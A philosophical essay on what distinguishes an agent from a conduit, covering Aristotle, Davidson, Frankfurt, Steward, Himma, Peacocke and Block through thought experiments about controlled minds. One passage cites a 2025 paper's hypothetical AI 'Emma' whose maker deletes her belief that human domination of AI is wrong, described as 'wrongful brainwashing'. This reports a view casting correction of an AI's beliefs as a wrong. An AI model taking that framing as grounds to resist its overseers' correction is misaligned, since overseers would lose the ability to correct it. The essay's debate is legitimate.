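# What Makes Something an Agent Rather Than a Conduit

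## Agency, action and what a conduit is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. It notes that in a very broad sense agency is everywhere, since anything that changes something else acts on it, as acid acts on zinc. Philosophers of action usually mean something narrower, in which a woman who shuts a window acts but a gust that slams it does not. A conduit is a being or thing through which someone else's thought or decision takes effect, without being its source, as a pen is for its writer. Whether a person could ever be a conduit is harder to say and depends on what acting is.

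### The staff, the wind and the tyrant

In *Physics*, Aristotle works out what it means for one thing to move another by considering a chain in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff, and the staff moves a stone. He thinks both the staff and the man move the stone, but the man does so "more strictly", because he could move the stone without the staff, but the staff moves nothing unless he moves it.

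Aristotle then describes a chain in which A causes motion although nothing else moves it, A moves B, and B moves C. A and B together still make up a thing that moves itself if C is removed, but B and C do not if A is removed, because B only passes on motion that comes from A. In the man with the staff, A would be whatever in him starts the movement, B his arm and C the staff. Aristotle also holds that every such chain has to stop at a first mover, since an endless series has no first member.

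Everyday speech roughly distinguishes agents from instruments. If Jones swings a bat and hits a ball through a window, people say that Jones broke the window, not that the bat did, although the bat's movement was one of the causes. The American philosopher Donald Davidson took this as a mark of agency. He held that only an agent's deeds stretch to include their consequences, which Joel Feinberg had named the accordion effect. The mark doesn't match everyday speech perfectly, because people do say that the ball broke the window. Davidson had to treat that as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

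A staff is not an agent because it has no mind, but people are harder to classify. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes acts that earn praise or blame from those that earn pardon by where their "moving principle" lies. An act is compulsory when that principle is outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when he is carried somewhere by a wind or by men who have him in their power. Since both examples count as compulsion, it makes no difference to Aristotle whether the outside cause has a mind. An act is voluntary when the principle is in the person himself and he knows the particular circumstances, such as what he is doing, to whom, and with what.

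Aristotle applies the test to a man whose parents and children are held by a tyrant, who will kill them unless the man does something base. He calls such acts mixed, but nearer to the voluntary, because the principle that moves the man's limbs is in him and he has the power to do the thing or not. He says the same of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. So a man can still be the agent of an act that someone else deliberately got him to do. Aristotle also rejects the plea that pleasant things force us from outside. Everyone acts for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so that reasoning would make every act compulsory.

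A chain can also have people in the middle. In the translation of the same work in Standard Ebooks' *The Will*, Aristotle describes deliberation as a search backwards along a chain of causes that stops when it reaches ourselves. He adds that what our friends can do, we can in a manner do too, since we set them to work. But a friend, unlike a staff, has a moving principle of his own, and Aristotle does not explain how to divide the deed between the friend and the person who set him to work. Davidson later raised a version of this difficulty in a footnote. He says that if Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally, we will certainly not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, though we may or may not say that Jones killed him.

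### The standard causal theory

The test of origin is sensible but incomplete. Heartbeats and hiccups start inside a person, but neither is something he does. We still need to explain what has to be inside him, and how it has to work, for something to count as his action.

Most philosophers of action now begin from the answer Davidson gave in his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Someone flips a switch because he wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson called this combination of desire and belief the primary reason for the act. In general, a primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of act and a belief that this act is of that kind, and Davidson claimed that it also causes the act. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute,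 credits him with breaking that consensus. His main argument is that a man can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. He may have wanted for years to annoy his neighbour, but be playing the trumpet tonight only because he has a concert tomorrow. On Davidson's view, the concert is his real reason because it is the one that caused him to play.

The theory allows that people do things they don't intend. The man who flips the switch may also alert a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson counts flipping the switch and alerting the burglar as one event under two descriptions, and an event is an action if the person did it intentionally under at least one description. So a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea, and thereby fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, has sunk the ship. If a wave throws him against the same button, the ship still sinks,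 but he has not acted. Later versions of the theory add intentions as a separate kind of mental state that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, but they keep the basic idea that behaviour is action when the subject's own mental states cause it in the right way.

Those last four words matter a great deal, as Davidson showed with an example that Speaks (2004) quotes in full in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief cause exactly the movement that they would justify from his point of view, yet he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

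The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the climber from a nephew who means to murder his uncle and, while driving to the uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The climber's case is more damaging to the theory because he does not act at all, whereas the nephew is at least driving. Davidson first believed he could define "the right way" without circularity, but later gave up. The philosopher Helen Steward argues that the clause has survived so long because it can only be spelled out as "the way that makes the agent the source of the movement", which is what the theory set out to explain.

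Under the theory, whether a movement is an action depends on which mental states produced it and whether they did so properly. How the person acquired those states makes no difference, which matters for understanding conduits. If a neuroscientist had planted the man's desire to light the room, the theory as it stands would still count flipping the switch as his action, a point that philosophers who write about manipulation have emphasized.

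### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argues that a person acts when the movement of his body is under his guidance. He objects that causal theorists look for what makes a movement an action in what happens before it, when they should look at what happens during it. Guidance does not require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to brake or steer if he needs to.

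An account based on guidance can explain the climber case with little difficulty. Once the climber loses his nerve, his fingers open regardless of what he would prefer, and he cannot correct them. Speaks mentions that causal theorists could also use continued guidance to repair their account. In simple bodily actions, the right kind of causation would be the kind that keeps guiding the movement until it ends.

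Frankfurt's account applies to animals as well as humans. He compares a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. The legs may trace the same pattern in both cases, but only in the first does the spider move them. Frankfurt also saw that a movement can be guided without anyone acting. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, and some mechanism adjusts them precisely, but the person does not widen them. So in action the guidance must belong to the subject and not merely to a mechanism inside the subject. Frankfurt says less about what makes guidance the subject's own, which we need to know to decide whether a controlled person still acts.

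### Agent causation

Another objection to the causal theory is that it leaves out the agent. Beliefs and desires cause movements, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens, almost a conduit for his own states of mind. David Velleman made a version of this objection in 1992, arguing that someone can disown the very desire that moves him, so being moved by a desire cannot amount to taking part in the action. Alfred Mele replied that a person who disowns his motive still takes part, though defectively, and that no desire could play the agent's role anyway, because desires do not deliberate or decide.

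Believers in agent causation bring the agent back simply by making the person, a lasting thing, the cause of an action, rather than any event in the person. Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher usually credited with the view, described an agent in 1788 as having "power over the determinations of his own will". Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in the twentieth century. He opened his 1964 lecture "Human Freedom and the Self" with Aristotle's example of the staff, and concluded that each of us, when we act, is a prime mover whom nothing else moves.

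Most philosophers have not accepted agent causation, the idea that a person as such causes his actions. C. D. Broad pointed out that a person exists for decades, so if the person as such causes his arm to rise, that doesn't explain why it rises at noon rather than at five past. Davidson offered a dilemma. If causing the action is a further event, we have to ask whether that event is also an action, and the same problem arises again. If it is not a further event, "he caused his action" tells us no more than "he acted". The second half of the dilemma seems stronger. Agent causation describes exactly what people want an agent to be, a place where the chain of causes stops, but it doesn't explain how anything could be one.

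### Determinism, and Steward's view

Much of the argument about agents concerns determinism. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) borrows a definition of determinism as the thesis that a complete statement of the facts at any one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that free and responsible action can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. The usual incompatibilist argument is that it seems unfair to blame someone for what he could not have avoided.

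Steward argues instead that determinism would rule out agency itself, and responsibility only as a result, because nothing can be responsible unless it is an agent. She thinks an agent has a two-way power, at the time of acting, to do a thing or not do it. No desire or resolution is enough to produce a movement; the agent still has to make it. In making it, the agent settles what will happen to its body. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled that, the agent would have nothing left to settle.

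Steward requires only that there be some description of the movement under which the animal could have refrained. A bored cat that has spotted a mouse may be unable not to stalk it, but she still counts the stalking as the cat's action, because the cat can vary its route, its speed and where it stops. Unlike Chisholm, she does not think agents cause their actions. On her view, an action is an agent's causing of something else, in the first instance a movement of its body.

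Steward's evidence for the two-way power comes mostly from how people think. Infants only a few months old already treat animate things differently from inanimate ones, adults find weakness of will easy to understand, and some experiments by Shaun Nichols suggest that people credit agents, but not objects, with the ability to have done otherwise. Steward admits that this way of thinking might be confused, but she thinks the burden of proof lies on whoever claims so, since it probably evolved because it fits something real. The evidence is uneven. Picking out self-moving things doesn't show that infants believe in an open future, and a compatibilist can accept that agents settle matters while insisting that this also happens in a deterministic world, as part of the causal chain. Only the Nichols findings bear directly on belief in an open future, and Steward herself has doubts about how he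 framed them.

### Four things to keep apart

When someone is being controlled, people tend to conclude all at once that he is a puppet, and so not free, not to blame, and perhaps not even really there. It helps to separate the ideas involved. Agency is the capacity to act. Free will is a stronger kind of control over one's acts, and philosophers disagree on whether it requires an open future or something more modest. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Consciousness is having experiences at all.

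Steward's cat acts, but nobody holds it responsible. The man in the wind is fully conscious but does nothing. People jiggle their feet and pace about without attending to it, and on Steward's view those are actions too, although a strict causal theorist has to look for a desire that caused them. Someone can also be responsible without acting, as when he fails to feed a child in his care. The man who obeys Aristotle's tyrant does act, yet we may pardon or even praise him. Whether we blame someone is therefore poor evidence of whether he acted.

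### Two conditions on being an agent

Two recurring claims about agents are easy to confuse. Under the origination condition, a subject is an agent only if its thoughts and actions begin in it and nobody else deliberately causes them. Under the control condition, a subject acts only if it guides its own behaviour and could correct it as it goes. The control condition concerns what the subject is doing and could do at the time, rather than the history that matters for the origination condition.

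The climber shows that origination is not enough for action. Nobody planted his wish to be rid of the rope, yet he does not act, because he has lost control of his hands. The man who obeys the tyrant is a harder case for the origination condition. He guides what he does from start to finish, but someone else has deliberately brought it about. If that counts as deliberately causing his action, he is not an agent under this condition, and the same may be true of everyone who has ever taken advice or accepted a job. Defenders of the condition may reply that a threat only gives the man a reason, and that his decision still begins with him. That reply is fair, but it narrows the condition a good deal, to cases where a controller produces the decision itself.

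The origination condition also differs from Steward's. A deterministic world without a controller meets half of it, because no one deliberately causes another person's decisions. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether decisions would "begin" in people in such a world. A controller could also exist in a world where determinism is false.

The spider on strings fails both conditions, since the boy starts and corrects each movement. The staff fails both too, since the man does the same with it. We therefore can't tell from either case which failure matters. To find out, we need a case where someone else has caused a subject's thoughts but the subject may still be guiding what it does.

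## One person who controls all another's thoughts and movements

Suppose a man deliberately causes a woman's every thought and movement. He has a device that acts on her brain and nerves, and he can always tell what state they are in. One evening he wants her to go out and buy milk. He makes her remember that the bottle is empty, weigh the rain against a morning without tea, and decide to go. She puts on her coat and walks to the shop. She notices nothing unusual, and neither would a neighbour who met her on the way.

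This description leaves open how her legs come to move. The controller might produce her thoughts and her steps separately and keep them in time with each other. Her decision to walk to the shop would then have no effect on her legs. If he made her decide to stay at home but sent her legs the same signals, she would still walk to the shop. Alternatively, he might produce only her thoughts and let them move her legs as anyone's thoughts do, in which case she would stay at home if he made her decide to.

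On the standard causal theory, whether a controlled woman walks to the shop herself depends on whether her decision causes her steps. If her controller chooses her decision but moves her legs separately from it, he is walking her to the shop. If the decision moves her legs, she walks there herself, even though he chose it. Some disagreement about human puppets may arise because people imagine different cases.

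It also matters how finely he controls her. Suppose roadworks have closed the pavement. If he has planted only the decision to go, she sees the barrier and crosses the road, guiding her walk much as Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car. If he causes each thought as it occurs, she notices the barrier and crosses only because he makes her. If his attention wandered, she would walk straight into it, so he is the one ready to correct her walk. If we take "every thought and movement" literally, then, she is like the spider on strings, and fails the control condition as well as the origination condition. She can meet the control condition while failing the origination condition only if he leaves some of the guidance to her.

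### Her body, then her thoughts

Suppose he controls her limbs but not her thoughts, and walks her to the shop. The walk is not her action, just as Aristotle's man does not act when the wind carries him off. This is true even if she wants milk and decides to go just as he starts moving her legs, because her decision doesn't cause them to move. But she is still an agent, because she can work out how to get free or count her steps to stay calm, and these are things she does.

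Taking over her thoughts as well seems to remove whatever agency she had left. How much it removes depends on how much of ordinary thinking is something people do. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, examines Galen Strawson's argument that very little of it is. The only mental events Strawson counts as actions are volition and what he calls catalysis, in which a person prepares her mind to receive thoughts. He excludes decisions, judgments and creative ideas because, he argues, nobody intentionally controls how thinking turns out. Someone looking for a rhyme can repeat the line to herself and wait, but she can't choose which word will come to mind. Strawson also reports that his own thinking feels this way.

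If Strawson is right, a controller who plants a judgment in the woman's mind doesn't take an action away from her, since judging was never an action. To do that, he would have to replace her willing, or her efforts to put her mind to a question. Seli raises problems for both the argument about control and the argument from how thinking feels. Strawson's claim that deciding isn't an action is the hardest part to accept, because deciding seems a clear example of something people do. Still, nobody chooses most of her thoughts before she has them, so an origination condition that required this would leave no agents at all, even without controllers.

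The informative version of the case is therefore the one where he plants her decision to walk, the decision moves her legs, and she guides the walk. The walk is then her action under both the causal theory and the control condition, even though he made the decision for her.

### Persuasion

Now suppose he throws the device away and tells her that the milk has run out and the shop closes at eight. He says this to get her to go to the shop, and she goes. Almost everyone would say that she decided and acted.

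*Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) makes a similar distinction while discussing when we should accept that others have thoughts as real as our own. It allows that other people may influence the thoughts of an "independent" party by how they interact with him, as long as they do not implant them directly. The distinction is intuitive but needs explaining, because the persuader and the man with the device both cause her decision on purpose.

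The device's infallibility doesn't explain why it is worse than persuasion, because we can imagine a persuader who never fails either. He knows the woman so well that he can always find a true and relevant remark that will persuade her to go. Her walk is then as certain as it was with the device, and just as much what he wanted. She still seems to be the agent, because the remark works only through her own judgment of it. If she had known about a carton in the freezer, she would have stayed home despite that remark, and he would have needed a better one. The device would have sent her out whether or not she had any reason to go. When he used it, she lost the chance to assess what he wanted her to believe.

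A lie is harder to classify. If he falsely tells her the milk has run out, she still weighs his claim and acts on it. Aristotle might not call what she does voluntary, because she is wrong about the circumstances, but she is still the one who does it. Dishonest persuasion can make the persuader responsible for much of what follows without turning the listener into something like a staff.

### The same thoughts without a controller

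In another version, a freak electrical discharge in the woman's brain, rather than a controller, produces the same memory of the empty bottle and the same decision to go. Her decision then moves her legs, and she crosses the road when she reaches the barrier. A discharge is extremely unlikely to produce a sensible train of thought, but the example doesn't require it to be likely.

In the discharge case, the woman herself is the same as when the controller planted the decision. She has the same beliefs and would respond in the same way to rain, traffic or a closed shop. It is hard to see how the walk could be her action in one case but not the other. The cases differ only in whether somebody meant this to happen, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether that intention matters.

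The two cases could still differ in what happens afterward. A controller who stays at his device may have plans for tomorrow and may correct her if she turns back, whereas the discharge is over. To compare the cases fairly, we have to suppose that he plants one decision and then leaves her alone.

### A minute or a lifetime

People tend to react differently to a minute of control and a lifetime of it. If he controls the woman for only a minute, she has a past he had nothing to do with and plans she made herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that an agent's "self-governing policies" have the authority to speak for her. These policies specify which desires she will treat as giving her reasons, and they help make her the same agent over time. If she gave up milk last year, a sudden wish for it would conflict with her own policy, which gives us a reason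 to call the wish foreign to her.

If he has controlled her since birth, her policies come from him too, so the same test can no longer identify any of her wishes as foreign. Some people will conclude that lifetime control is worse, because she never had a chance to become anyone in particular. Others will say that the character he gave her is hers, because she has no other.

A more useful question is what would happen if the device broke. Agency is a capacity, and a being can have it without using it, just as a sleeping swimmer still has the ability to swim. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) similarly distinguishes possessing moral agency from exercising it. If the woman began to think and move for herself after a moment's confusion, then she had the capacity to act and the man had been preventing her from using it. If she fell to the floor and never formed another thought, she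 had probably lacked that capacity.

A woman controlled for only a minute would almost certainly recover the ability to think and act for herself. After a lifetime of control, she might or might not, since a brain that has never had to produce a thought might be unable to. The length of the control matters here mainly as evidence of what she can do without it. Whether her pain would matter morally is a separate question, because a being might be able to suffer without being able to act.

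### Black and Jones

A controller may also be ready to intervene but never need to. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used such a case against the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. His first example, in which a man is threatened but acts for his own reasons, doesn't refute the principle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that the man is still responsible, because coercion excuses people only if the threat makes them act. But he also had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered severe consequences.

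Frankfurt therefore described a case in which a person has no alternative. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal himself. He is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide, so he waits while Jones makes up his mind. If he saw that Jones was going to decide against it, he would make sure that Jones decided to do it and did. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

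Jones could not have avoided the act, but Black is no part of the reason Jones did it. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without bringing it about, and that a person who acts in such circumstances may well be responsible.

Incompatibilist critics have questioned how Black could know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that earlier events fix what Jones will do, and incompatibilists think this rules out responsibility. If the sign is merely reliable, Jones might still decide otherwise, so he has an alternative.

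Others accept the example but dispute its importance. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that Frankfurt has shown that responsibility doesn't require control, in the sense of being able to do otherwise, but not that responsibility is consistent with determinism. An incompatibilist can agree that Jones is responsible and still think determinism rules out responsibility for another reason, such as the way it would actually produce people's decisions. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* was written by a compatibilist but calls the literature on these examples a dead end. Frankfurt had hoped to avoid questions about what it takes to be able to do otherwise, but much of the debate over his example is now about those questions.

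We only need to accept that Jones acts to learn something about agency from the example, and that is far less controversial than whether he is responsible. Steward could probably accept it too, since Jones seems to keep the two-way power she describes. He can still start to decide the other way, which is what Black is watching for. Black may know Jones's mind better than anyone, but *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* rightly notes that being able to infer someone's thoughts is different from being able to control them.

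Black's case shows that the control condition is ambiguous. In one sense Jones cannot correct his course, because Black would stop him if he began to have second thoughts. In another sense he can, because his ability to notice a mistake and change direction is intact. A driver with working brakes is guiding his car downhill even if a stranger in the back seat would grab the wheel as soon as he touched the brakes. The control condition is more plausible if it concerns the subject's working abilities and not what a bystander would do.

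One person can also control another's thoughts by removing some of them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI system named Emma, who forms beliefs of her own during training. Her maker, OpenMind, erases or changes those that conflict with its goals for her. When she begins to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. Each belief that OpenMind leaves untouched may still have originated with Emma, but OpenMind has deliberately shaped her beliefs as a whole. An origination condition applied to one thought at a time would overlook much of this control.

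### Three readings of the origination condition

There are at least three ways to understand the origination condition, and they give different verdicts on the cases.

On the uncaused reading, a thought or action begins in a subject only if nothing earlier causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that agency involves initiating action, and some philosophers add that an agent can do this spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. Some of them appeal to uncaused acts of the will, but they still allow that reasons and intentions can strongly or even decisively influence what an agent does. The uncaused reading is more extreme, since it would disqualify the woman who goes out because someone told her when the shop closes. It also can't explain what is special about controllers, because it rules out every earlier cause equally.

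On the nearest-cause reading, a movement begins in the woman if its immediate cause is a state of her own, whatever produced that state. Defenders of the standard causal theory explain initiation this way.

The state has to belong to her mind, not just be somewhere inside her body. When the controller moves her leg by stimulating a nerve, the nearest cause of the movement is a contraction in her own muscle, which is inside her body but not part of her mind. Semler describes an extraterrestrial that speaks English and mixes with humans, and asks whether we should change our minds about its moral agency if we found that its brain consisted of shrunken humans in a tiny control room. If those humans chose its every move, the choices would be made inside the extraterrestrial but would not seem to be its own.

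On the no-controller reading, a thought or action begins in a subject if no other being intends it. This wording is too broad, because Black intends exactly what Jones does. The reading must require that no other being both intends and causes the result. The table applies this corrected version, alongside the other two readings and the control condition.

| Case | Uncaused | Nearest cause | No controller | Control condition |
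|---|---|---|---|---|
| He moves only her body | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| He causes every thought and every movement separately | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| He plants a decision and she manages the walk | Fails | The walk passes, the decision fails | Fails | The walk passes |
| He persuades her with reasons | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A discharge produces the same decision | Fails | The walk passes, the decision fails | Passes | The walk passes |
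| Black stands by while Jones decides | Fails if Jones's decision has any cause | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the readings mentions how long the control lasts, so a minute and a lifetime get the same entries.

The no-controller reading is wrong about persuasion, because it puts good advice in the same category as the device. Its defenders could exclude only controllers who bypass the subject's judgment. That would no longer exclude the persuader, but the discharge also bypasses her judgment, and nobody intends it. With this change, whether her judgment is bypassed seems to matter much more than whether anyone intends to control her.

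The nearest-cause reading handles persuasion well. It also gives a sensible answer when someone's decision to walk is planted, which is that she originates the walk but not the decision. This suggests that a person can be the origin of some steps in a process without being the origin of all of them. But the reading makes no use of the controller's intention, so it abandons half of the origination condition as currently stated.

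### Himma's direct-cause requirement

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma sets out a requirement close to the nearest-cause reading. He writes that philosophers generally take two capacities to be necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency, and so for being accountable for one's behaviour. These are the capacity to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong. To choose freely, a being must at least be the direct cause of its behaviour, so it has not freely chosen anything that something else directly causes it to do.

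This requirement concerns moral agency, which Himma distinguishes from agency as such. To him, people and dogs are both agents because they perform acts, while trees are not because growing leaves is not an act. Dogs cannot deliberate on reasons, so he does not count them as rational agents. If the woman fails the direct-cause requirement, then, she has not chosen freely, but she may still have acted. Himma also allows for artificial agents, which other agents manufacture on purpose, so on his account something can have a maker and still be an agent.

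In Himma's example, A injects B with a drug that makes B so angry that he cannot control himself. Himma concludes that B has not freely chosen what he then does. This seems right, but the word "direct" doesn't explain why. The injection causes anger, and the anger causes the behaviour. Anger is a state of B's own mind, so B's behaviour does begin in him on the nearest-cause reading.

Himma could reply that the anger is not B himself, and that B as a person must be the cause. That reply would bring Himma close to agent causation and its difficulties. A simpler explanation is that B is excused because he cannot resist his anger. An equally irresistible anger caused by a tumour would excuse him just as much. On this explanation, the example is about a lack of control, and A's part matters mainly for blaming A.

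B may also still be acting. A man in an overpowering rage can aim at a particular vase and throw again if he misses. He guides each throw even though he can't stop himself from throwing things. This suggests that a person can meet the control condition for a movement and still lack the freedom that moral agency requires. The woman with the planted decision could be in a similar position.

### Why should it matter that the cause is deliberate?

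The best reason to think intention matters is that the controller has his own aims, and the woman's behaviour follows them. If he wanted bread, she would come home with bread. If she started to turn back, he would intervene. His reasons explain why she has hers, so a full explanation of her walk includes both. An electrical discharge has no reasons, so if one caused her behaviour, hers would be the only reasons in the explanation. When someone else's plan explains what a person does, it is natural to think that the deed belongs to the planner.

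This argument explains why control by a person feels like a takeover while control by a storm feels like an accident. It also explains why Black is harmless, since his aims have no effect on what Jones does.

The best objection is that whether the woman acts should depend on the woman. Suppose that she is the same, down to the last cell, after he has planted the decision as she is after the discharge. In both cases she would cross at the barrier, and would turn round if she remembered the carton in the freezer. It would be odd if she was walking to the shop in one case and merely moving along the pavement in the other because of what someone intended an hour earlier. Aristotle drew no such distinction between being carried off by the wind and being carried off by captors.

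A defender can reply that two things may be exactly alike and still differ because of their history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not a banknote, because the wrong people printed it, and perhaps actions are similar. But history matters for banknotes because they are meant to show that a bank issued them. Acting seems more like swimming, which we identify by what someone is doing and is able to do. The reply works better for authorship, because whose idea the walk was does depend on history.

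The argument about the controller's aims also has a problem. Much of its force comes from his readiness to step in if she turns back, but intention and readiness don't always occur together. A man might plant one decision, intending the result, and then do nothing to maintain it. A disease might restore the same wish every time she resisted it, without anyone intending this. The disease seems to threaten her agency more than the man does. If that is right, the threat comes from something repeatedly overriding her attempts to correct herself, which deliberate controllers happen to be good at doing.

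The no-controller reading would also make agency depend on distant facts. Semler considers the argument that computer systems are never fully independent of their designers, and answers that humans aren't either, because their genes, evolution and parents "design" them, and on some views a god does too. Genes and evolution have no intentions, but a god might. If a god had intended and caused every human decision, the no-controller reading would imply that no human had ever acted, even though people would deliberate and move just as they do now. Some believers might accept this, but for everyone else it is a good reason to doubt the reading.

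Deliberate control can still be a serious wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls what OpenMind does to Emma "wrongful brainwashing" because it intentionally and systematically manipulates her beliefs and goals. A disease that erased the same beliefs would harm her without wronging her. This may explain much of why people feel that a controller takes away something nature could not. But Emma need not have stopped being an agent to have been brainwashed, and OpenMind erases the belief because it fears what she would do with it.

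The idea of a conduit also involves intention, since someone else's thought or decision has to take effect. The discharge can't make the woman a conduit, but the controller can, even if he plants only one decision and leaves the walk to her. His decision to have milk in the house takes effect through her, and she also walks to the shop, guides her steps and crosses at the barrier. So the same person can apparently be a conduit for a decision and the agent of the act that carries it out.

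## A body controlled from a distance

The man with the device knew what he wanted the woman to do and chose her movements accordingly. A machine that only looks things up could also control a body, even from another planet.

### Peacocke's Martian marionette

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a body controlled from a distance in *Sense and Content* (1983), and *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (Cameron, 2013) sets out the case in detail. "The Body" is an ordinary human body without a brain. Radio links connect a computer on Mars to the nerves that would have led to The Body's brain. The intelligent Martians who built the computer gave it a huge but finite stock of conditional statements. Each specifies what a typical human with a certain history would do in response to a certain stimulation. The computer also has a record of The Body's history.

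Suppose someone offers The Body a cup of tea. Nerves in its ears send signals to Mars, where the computer finds the entry for those signals and the history before them, then sends back a reply that makes The Body say "Yes, please". If The Body had just drunk three cups, a different entry would have applied and it would have declined. Someone who lived next door to it for years might find it talkative, bad with names and careful on stairs. She could predict what it would do by assuming it had beliefs and desires, as she does with her other neighbours. She has never looked inside their heads either, so she would naturally call it a thinker.

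Peacocke denies that it is one. He thinks we have a strong intuition that The Body has no propositional attitudes, meaning states such as believing or wanting something, and that "it is just a Martian marionette". In everyday psychology, experiences produce beliefs, memory preserves them, and beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions. His reason is that The Body and the computer have no states related to each other in these ways. A woman who believes that the milk is in the fridge can use that one belief to make tea, answer a question or write a shopping list. The computer would have a separate entry for each of these, with no single belief behind all three.

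If Peacocke is right, the standard causal theory implies that The Body never acts, because no desire or belief causes its hand to reach for the cup. Unlike the woman with the planted decision, The Body has no thoughts.

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, thinks that the Martians' intentions and their distance from The Body are dispensable and misleading parts of the story. The word "marionette" suggests a puppeteer, but the Martians could build the computer and then forget about it. If someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside The Body, he argues, our considered opinion of The Body's mental life should stay the same. Byrne also points out that if the Martians' intentions did matter, we would have to find out whether the Martians think before we could find out whether The Body does. But the Martians might be marionettes worked from Venus, and the Venusians might be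 marionettes worked from Pluto, so we might never reach an answer. This is a serious problem only for people who believe, like the philosophers Byrne is discussing, that an ideal observer could always discover what someone thinks.

Byrne calls Peacocke's verdict debatable, and Cameron rejects it. She defends interpretationism, on which a being has a thought exactly when someone could interpret it as having that thought, at least in suitable circumstances. The Body meets this standard, so she counts it as a thinker and argues that the intuition against it can be discredited. Her view explains how we can know other people's minds without knowing anything about their brains, and it avoids prejudice against creatures built differently from us. But she leaves aside how mental states cause behaviour, and admits that she therefore can't deal fully with Peacocke's reason for his verdict.

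### Block's stored conversations

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

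Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", however well it talks. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation and stored it. "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers," he writes. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else has thought of, and calls both of them conduits for intelligence. The person at the other end of a radio thinks of a reply after hearing the question, whereas the programmers thought of theirs beforehand and might all be dead by the time anyone asks. Their thoughts still reach the questioner through the machine, much as a writer's thoughts reach a reader through an old letter.

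Block argues that a machine designed by people can still have intelligence of its own if engineers give it general ways of learning and solving problems. In the same way, a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if her parents did a great deal to produce it. The string machine is a conduit because its makers thought of the particular answers it gives.

A person can be a conduit in this sense too. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time and copies each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, though Jones appears to be a genius. Jones acts, since he chose the trick and moves the pieces, but he doesn't work out which moves to make.

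Block gives a reason to doubt that the string machine fails to think because its programmers did the thinking for it. In a footnote, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would be just as elementary. He also notes that the stored conversations could conceivably exist without anyone having written them. The accidental machine would give the same clever answers, but they would not be anyone's thoughts, so the machine would not be a conduit for anyone.

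This is awkward for the origination condition, at least on the no-controller reading. Nobody deliberately causes what the accidental machine prints, yet it seems no closer to being an agent than the original. A defender can say that the condition is necessary for agency but not sufficient, so the accidental machine may fail for another reason. That is true, but the other reason is that the machine works too simply, which also disqualifies the original. So although the programmers explain where the original machine's clever answers came from, we don't need to mention them to explain why it doesn't think.

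No one could build the machine as described. Block estimates, using a figure he admits is arbitrary, that an hour's conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair, but intuitions about the machine deserve some caution, since nobody has experience of anything like it.

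Block's argument doesn't require thinkers to resemble humans. He imagines other Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, are too poor to count as thinking.

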